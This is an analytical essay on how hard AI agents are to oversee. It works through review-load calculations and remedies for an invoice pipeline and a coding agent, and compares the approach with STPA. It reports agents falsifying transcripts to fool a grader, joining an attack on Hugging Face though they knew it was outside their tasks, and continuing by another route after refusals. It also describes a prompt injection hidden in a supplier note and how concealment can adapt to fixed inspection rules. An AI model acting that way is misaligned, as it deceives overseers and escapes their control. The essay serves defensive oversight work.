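Finding out what had happened also took a lot of work. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI computing, which OpenAI provided free. They had more than 1,000 very long transcripts to review, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

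### Agents that conceal what they do

In Perrow's theory, failed parts can mislead people, but they do not deliberately hide anything. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island would have given the same wrong indication whether or not anyone was checking it.

Some of the agents in the July incident tried to change the transcripts that recorded what they had done. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in such tampering, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries METR found were small tests, but more careful tampering would have been harder to detect.

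Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool an automatic grader that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. METR saw no sign in the agents' written reasoning that they wanted to deceive people. But the investigators relied on the same transcripts, so a record altered to fool the grader could have misled them too.

Concealment differs from ordinary accidents because an agent can adapt to the checks on it. A faulty meter is just as likely to be wrong on the day of an inspection as on any other day. Suppose half of a company's payments are above £1,000, and the company inspects only those. If errors are equally common above and below that amount, the inspection would expose about half of them. But if an agent knew the rule and wanted to hide its errors, it could keep every bad payment below £1,000, and the same inspection would expose none.

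Planted errors behave like ordinary faults, so they do not test whether reviewers can catch concealment. An assessor worried about concealment also needs a test in which a person or another model actively tries to get errors past the reviewers. Auditors face a similar problem with dishonest employees, so fraud prevention methods may be more useful here than a theory of accidents. For example, a company can keep its records where the employees it is checking cannot change them.

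Concealment is less clearly a problem of autonomy. An agent that needs approval for every action can still write a misleading request. Working unsupervised gives an agent more opportunity to conceal things, but the agent also needs the ability, a reason, and some influence over the evidence people will see. An assessor can record that influence as a link from the system to its own records. In the invoice pipeline, the supplier-record updater has such a link and misleads the approver without intending to.

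Agents can also act despite having information that should stop them. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they had recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Unlike a stuck valve, an agent can recognise a limit and still cross it. Overseers therefore cannot rely on an agent's knowledge of its limits and have to enforce them in ways it cannot bypass.

### How autonomy and complexity could be connected

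The evidence so far fits more than one account of how autonomy and complexity affect the difficulty of oversight, and these accounts lead to different predictions. Each may make oversight harder by itself. Autonomy may instead act only through complexity, by letting agents create or discover links. Or autonomy and complexity may increase each other over time.

| Account | Lower autonomy while keeping every link | Keep autonomy but block new links | Leave the system alone for several months |
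|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes (A → D and C → D) | Oversight gets easier | Autonomy still makes oversight harder | No particular trend |
| Autonomy acts only through complexity (A → C → D) | No change | Autonomy no longer makes oversight harder | Difficulty grows only if agents form more links |
| Each increases the other (A ⇄ C, and C → D) | No immediate change, but fewer new links form later | The growth stops | Links and unapproved actions increase together |

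More autonomy may also make oversight harder partly through the new links it creates and partly in other ways. Suppose a company gives an agent more autonomy, and the share of errors that staff miss rises by 17 percentage points. When the company repeats the test with the new links blocked, the share rises by only 5 points. If blocking the links changed nothing else, about 12 points of the original rise came from the links and 5 from other effects of autonomy.

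In the third account, the increase can feed itself. Suppose a company adds 10 links to its system. Staff can no longer keep up with the approvals, so the company removes some of them, and the agents use their new freedom to create 5 more links. If each round adds half as many links as the one before, the total approaches

10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20

so the original change has twice the effect the company expected. If each round adds at least as many links as the last, the total keeps growing until someone intervenes.

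The lumberjack effect and the fading of an overseer's skills fit the account of separate causes, because neither requires new links. The July incident and the PocketOS case, in which the agent found a way into the live database, fit the account in which autonomy acts through complexity. Waymo decided to give its cars more autonomy after the power cut in San Francisco, which illustrates how complexity can lead to more autonomy. But nobody has documented the whole cycle in one organisation.

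Autonomy therefore still adds information after an assessor has rated the links in a design. It might add much less if the rating covered every link that an agent could create, but that is difficult, especially for an agent that can find security flaws its overseers do not know about. For such an agent, a high autonomy rating is a useful warning that the diagram may be incomplete.

### The gap in capability

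Model capability could explain part of the apparent effect of autonomy. Companies tend to give more autonomy to more capable models, whose errors may also be harder for people to recognise. Autonomous systems could therefore appear hard to oversee in a survey even if autonomy itself made no difference.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a "capability-control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

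where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control is the combined ability of people, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if the first grows faster than the second. But neither has an agreed measure, so the formula describes an idea and cannot yet produce a rating. A widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may still be sufficient, and a stable gap may already be dangerous.

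There is some direct evidence that an overseer's ability matters. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did. Both groups worked with the same kind of agent under the same arrangement, so differences in autonomy or complexity probably don't explain the result.

Overseers can use AI to narrow the gap, but this has limits too. METR's investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts for tampering, but it missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had set up the main message board. The investigators could not question the main model involved in the attack because OpenAI no longer made it available.

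The gap in ability may also matter less than it seems, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A person who could not have written a fast sorting program can still check that its output is in the right order. Checking is much harder for tasks with no clear test, such as judging whether a large program will be easy to maintain.

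*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that even systems with limited capabilities can be hard to control if they run at large scale or affect important decisions. A more skilled reviewer would probably find more of the coding agent's mistakes, but a more skilled approver in the invoice pipeline would still be comparing the payment with altered records.

To separate the effect of autonomy from that of the gap in ability between a model and its overseers, researchers could replace the model with a better one, keep the system's approvals and links the same, and see whether the same staff miss a larger share of errors. They would need to measure the share because a better model may make so few errors that staff miss fewer in total, even if each one is harder to find. Researchers could then keep the better model, give the staff better training or tools, and see whether the share falls.

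## A worked assessment of two AI systems

Most organisations have to decide whether their staff can oversee an AI system without running experiments like these first. They can still learn a lot from a drawing, a few counts and some planted errors. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw every part and every link. Include the models, databases and tools that several parts share, and the people who supply, approve or rely on the data.
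2. Mark each effect that nobody can undo, and note how long an error takes to reach it.
3. Count the hours of review the system needs in a day and the hours available, and calculate the review load ratio.
4. Rate the autonomy of each step that can change something outside itself.
5. List the links that the agents could create themselves.
6. Choose a remedy, change the drawing and the numbers to match, and go through the steps again.

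The autonomy rating comes after the drawing because the drawing shows which actions change data that other steps use, and those actions need their own ratings.

The search for new links has to include links the company has forbidden, because forbidding a link may not prevent it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit. Reid and colleagues add that if an agent has started other agents, stopping it may leave them running with nobody in charge. An assessor can check for this by stopping the agent and seeing what is still running.

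### The two systems compared

Suppose each system has one full-time reviewer. The coding agent changes 1,200 lines of code a day, and its reviewer can check 300 lines an hour. The invoice pipeline handles 2,000 payments a day, and its reviewer needs 30 seconds for each.

| | Coding agent | Invoice pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | One agent, an isolated copy of the program, automatic tests, a reviewer | Eight steps, the supplier records, a shared language model, an approver, the suppliers, the bank |
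| Effect nobody can undo | A fault harms customers after the merge | Money leaves the company |
| Time before it | As long as the reviewer wants | Less than a day |
| Review needed | 1,200 / 300 = 4 hours | 2,000 × 30 seconds = 16.7 hours |
| Review available | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Review load ratio | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Autonomy, on the ten-level scale | 7 for the day's edits | 5 for payments, 8 for changes to supplier records |
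| Links the agents could create | Any password or network service they can reach from the isolated copy | Few, unless text in an invoice can change what a step does |

The pipeline is less autonomous in its main job but harder to oversee. This ranking doesn't depend on the exact speed of review, because the coding agent's ratio would match the pipeline's only if the reviewer slowed to 72 lines an hour. Volume matters more, since at 500 invoices a day both systems would have a ratio of about 0.5. Even then, the pipeline would be harder to oversee, because more time at the same screen would not expose an altered supplier record.

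The coding agent's low ratio shows that the reviewer has four spare hours, which they could use for slower reading or better tests. The reviewer may still miss defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers with time to check fixed only 39% of the silent defects.

The invoice approver has no such choice. At the full 30 seconds per payment, the approver would clear 960 a day and leave 1,040 waiting, so the queue would reach 5,200 by the end of a five-day week. Clearing all 2,000 each day would leave 14.4 seconds for each. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of teams that review AI output, predicts that reviewers will choose to hurry. When other work is waiting, each minute spent on one item delays the rest, so it becomes rational to check fewer items and check them less thoroughly.

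Some evidence of this comes from outside AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured what people approve when given different amounts of information. The study divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens, and each person judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The last column below applies the study's median times to the 2,000 payments.

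| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Ratio for the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.1 |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.6 |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 2.7 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 2.3 |

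An approver with 14.4 seconds for each payment has slightly less time than the people who approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The comparison is rough, because people who had more information also took more time. In addition, half of the requests were unsafe, which probably made the volunteers more watchful than someone who sees a bad payment only occasionally. The last screen's advantage over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this may be due to chance, because the range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

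### Remedies for the pipeline

| Change | Hours needed | Hours available | Ratio | How it can go wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require approval at all eight steps | 133 | 8 | 16.7 | Approvers stop reading the requests | Less time per request, almost no refusals, missed planted errors |
| Employ three approvers | 16.7 | 24 | 0.7 | All three rely on the same altered records | All three approve the same planted error |
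| Hold changes to supplier records, and review only the 200 largest payments | 3.7 | 8 | 0.5 | Small payments contain errors, or changes reach the records by another route | Errors in a random sample, or records that changed without a request |
| Add an automatic checker for small payments, and a random sample of those it passes | 5.4 to 6.6 | 8 | 0.7 to 0.8 | The checker has the same faults as the other steps | The sample keeps containing errors that the checker passed |

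Requiring approval at every step would lower the pipeline's autonomy, but it would create 16,000 approval decisions a day. The company would need 17 full-time approvers, or its one approver would have 1.8 seconds for each decision. Nearly all the benefit would come from approving changes to the supplier records, which make up only 40 of the 16,000 decisions.

People faced with so many approval requests may switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. An approval rule can therefore exist on paper after people have stopped applying it, though these reports don't show how often users switch off approvals.

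Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long each stays open, how often reviewers refuse requests and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

Employing two more approvers would bring the ratio down to 0.7, but only for a time if the work keeps growing. Naito shows that if the hours needed grow by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' hours delays overload by just 2.6 years, because

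ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6

Slowing the growth would help for longer. Naito's argument is theoretical and concerns institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. A company has more control over how many invoices it receives, though it may be tempted to give a successful pipeline more work.

### Moving the review to where it matters

The company could instead hold each change to a supplier's record until a clerk has confirmed it. At three minutes each, 40 changes a day take two hours. The clerk should ring the supplier on a number from the signed contract, because a false invoice can include a false telephone number. Reviewing only the 200 largest payments takes another 1.7 hours, and the ratio falls to about 0.5.

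This stops the error that the original approval missed. If the extractor misreads a digit, the wrong number is held for the clerk while the payment drafter keeps using the correct one on file. The hold also gives the clerk enough time to finish the call. Only 200 payments need approval, which would take 1.8 hours at 33.2 seconds each, so the company can show the approver more on the screen.

The change lowers the supplier-record updater's autonomy rating from level 8 to level 5 and raises the rating for the 1,800 smaller payments from level 5 to level 7, because nobody approves those payments. The company has made most of its payments more autonomous, but the pipeline as a whole is easier to oversee.

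A ratio of 0.5 also leaves room for busy periods. In the simplest queueing model, with requests arriving at random, the average wait for a reviewer is L/(1 − L) times the length of a review, where L is the review load ratio. If a review takes three minutes, the average wait is 3 minutes at a ratio of 0.5 and 27 minutes at 0.9.

But the lower ratio shows only whether the company's staff can keep up, not whether the company can afford the errors they never see. At the 1% error rate per step assumed earlier, about 139 of the 1,800 smaller payments would contain an error each day. Reviewing all 1,800 would take 15 hours and, at £25 an hour, cost £375. If reviewers caught half of the errors, the review would be worth the money once the average error cost more than about £5.40.

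Standing rules for choosing what to review can also fail if they keep sending decisions back to the same person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved every action, while another first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

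The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133. The two arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why the rules did worse. The result is a reason for the accounts department to make the telephone call compulsory instead of asking the clerk whether a change looks right.

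### Shared faults and missing links

An automatic checker could cover the smaller payments, but the review load ratio alone would be a misleading measure of how well it worked. If the checker misses 10% of the 139 errors, it rejects about 125 payments a day and passes 14 bad ones. If it shares the other steps' language model and misses 60%, it rejects 56 and passes 83. If each rejected payment takes a minute to review, the worse checker creates less work and so has the lower ratio, 0.7 instead of 0.8.

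A person can detect the difference by comparing 100 randomly chosen passed payments a day with the original invoices. Over five days, the sample would contain about four errors with the better checker and 24 with the worse one. These figures assume that the checker rejects no correct payments and that the person recognises every error. Nobody can avoid a random sample by keeping false payments small, as they could with a fixed limit.

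The drawing may be incomplete. Suppose the sales department has an old program that can also edit supplier records. Its changes would bypass the clerk, but the ratio would stay at 0.5. The company could find this link by comparing the number of account numbers that changed in the records each day with the number of changes the clerk approved. If 43 account numbers changed and the clerk approved 40, three changes were made through a route missing from the drawing.

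Reid and colleagues recommend building a map of how information actually flows between agents. The map should include shared files as well as messages, because the false contact list in the AI Village spread through a file that one agent had created without telling the others. Reviewers can also try to reconstruct what happened in a few finished jobs. If they keep missing the same handover, the map or the log probably leaves it out.

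Links can also disappear. Dulac and colleagues describe how contaminated water in Walkerton, Canada, made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had earlier closed a laboratory that tested the water, and private companies took over the tests. Nobody required them to report contamination to the responsible ministries, so officials lost the information they needed to act. The same thing could happen in the invoice pipeline if suppliers' complaints about missing money started going to a chatbot that did not pass them to the accounts department. The company should therefore repeat the assessment whenever anything in the drawing changes, even if the agents stay the same.

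### When the coding agent releases its own work

Now suppose the company lets the coding agent release its changes to customers at 6 p.m. each day, without waiting for the reviewer. The reviewer starts at 9 the next morning and finishes at 1 p.m. The review still takes four of the eight hours available, so the ratio stays at 0.5.

But customers are now using the new code for up to 19 hours before the reviewer finishes checking it. If a fault shows each visitor another customer's address and the site has 100 visitors an hour, it could expose 1,900 addresses. Correcting the program would not undo those disclosures. The drawing has grown too, because the agent needs a way into the live system and may be able to reach customers' data through it. The coding agent is now harder to oversee than the pipeline with its held record changes, reversing the original ranking.

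An autonomy rating would have given some warning. If the assessor rates the agent's last action with effects outside the system, the agent has moved from level 5 to level 7. However, the company removed both the approval and the time for review at once. It could remove only the approval by delaying each release until 2 p.m. the next day and letting it go ahead unless the reviewer objects.

That arrangement is at level 6. On an ordinary day the reviewer can stop a fault just as well as before, but when the reviewer is ill, the release goes ahead unread. Autonomy therefore still matters here, even with the same delay and the same links. The company should count the releases that go out unread, since the review load ratio would not include them.

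It could also release each change to 1% of customers first, which would cut the number of exposed addresses in the example to about 19. This works only if someone checks before the wider release, and it may miss a fault that affects a small group of customers. The ratio also needs monitoring, because it would reach 1 if the agent's output doubled.

### Control loops instead of scores

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives engineers a more thorough way to look for dangerous interactions. It approaches safety as keeping a system within limits, and is based on the assumption that parts can cause an accident together even if none has failed. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends STPA for the kind of complex, tightly coupled system that Perrow described.

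The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out an analysis in four steps. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands to a process and uses the feedback it receives to update its internal picture of that process. The analyst then identifies how each command could be unsafe and, finally, why that might happen.

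A command can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the clerk's power to hold a payment.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The clerk lets a payment go to a false account |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The clerk holds a correct payment, and the supplier stops deliveries |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The clerk orders the hold after the bank has sent the money |
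| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The clerk releases the payment before the supplier has confirmed the number |

To explain why the clerk might let a payment go to a false account, the analyst looks at what the clerk believes. The clerk believes the account number on file is correct, and the only feedback comes from a screen that reads the same file. The clerk needs feedback from a source other than that file, such as a call to the supplier. Using STPA, the analyst finds this weakness without rating the pipeline's autonomy or complexity, by checking whether the person in control has the information and time to act.

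*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI agents. In its example, an agent can read a calendar, change events and send emails. A user books an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why, so the tools together reveal private information even though each one works correctly.

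Doshi and colleagues turn the results of the analysis into rules that software outside the agent enforces. The rules block some combinations of actions, require others, allow safe ones and refer the rest to a person. In the invoice pipeline, they could block any payment to an unconfirmed account, require a record of which invoice changed each number, allow small payments to unchanged accounts, and send new numbers to the clerk. In a formal model of their calendar example, an automatic search found ways to leak private data only when the rules were absent. This result is preliminary because it covers a limited number of steps and relies on correct labels for which data is private.

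STPA is better than the six-step procedure at explaining how a particular system could fail, but it does not show which of two systems needs more attention. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, in which analysts record an unsafe command even if a safeguard already exists and need not estimate how likely the command is. An analyst might note that an overloaded approver could miss a false account, but would not learn from STPA that the approver has half the hours needed.

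The two approaches may also differ in how much time and money they take. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA takes much less of both than older methods, and that it found every cause those methods found and many more. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which uses STPA to examine an AI tool for safety analysis, describes the method as labour-intensive. Both can be right, since a method can be faster than older ones and still take weeks. A company with dozens of AI systems could use the six steps to choose a few, and then apply STPA to those.

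### Matching oversight to each action

The 2026 Singapore Consensus advises matching human oversight to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action, which supports reviewing a few important actions instead of requiring approval everywhere. But if the company rated the pipeline's actions one at a time, it could easily end up with the faulty design it started with. Changing one line in the supplier records is simple, and anyone with the old number can change it back, so the updater would not need approval. Sending money is risky and hard to reverse, so every payment would need approval.

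The change to the records is reversible only until a payment relies on it. An assessor should therefore rate the risk and reversibility of the change together with everything that could follow from it before someone corrects it. The Singapore Consensus partly allows for this by asking whoever coordinates a group of agents to maintain oversight across the whole chain. The drawing in the six-step procedure makes that easier, because it shows which payments rely on which records.

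Hossain and colleagues describe another case where harmless actions add up to a forbidden one. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so the last request seems safe on its own. A program that tracked where each file's contents came from detected 89.2% of the violations in their tests, which included this kind and others. When the program blocked actions automatically, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

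Similar approval schemes already exist in software. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. The scheme blocks safe work if its categories are too broad, but very fine categories take a lot of effort to maintain. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request should also show whether the user could recover from the action. A request to change a bank account, for example, could accurately be labelled "reversible until the next payment".

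The Singapore Consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. A long run of approvals would be poor evidence of reliability because repeated approval can come from habit, tiredness or the pressure to deliver work, as *Let the Agent Do It?* warns. The random sample of payments would be better evidence.
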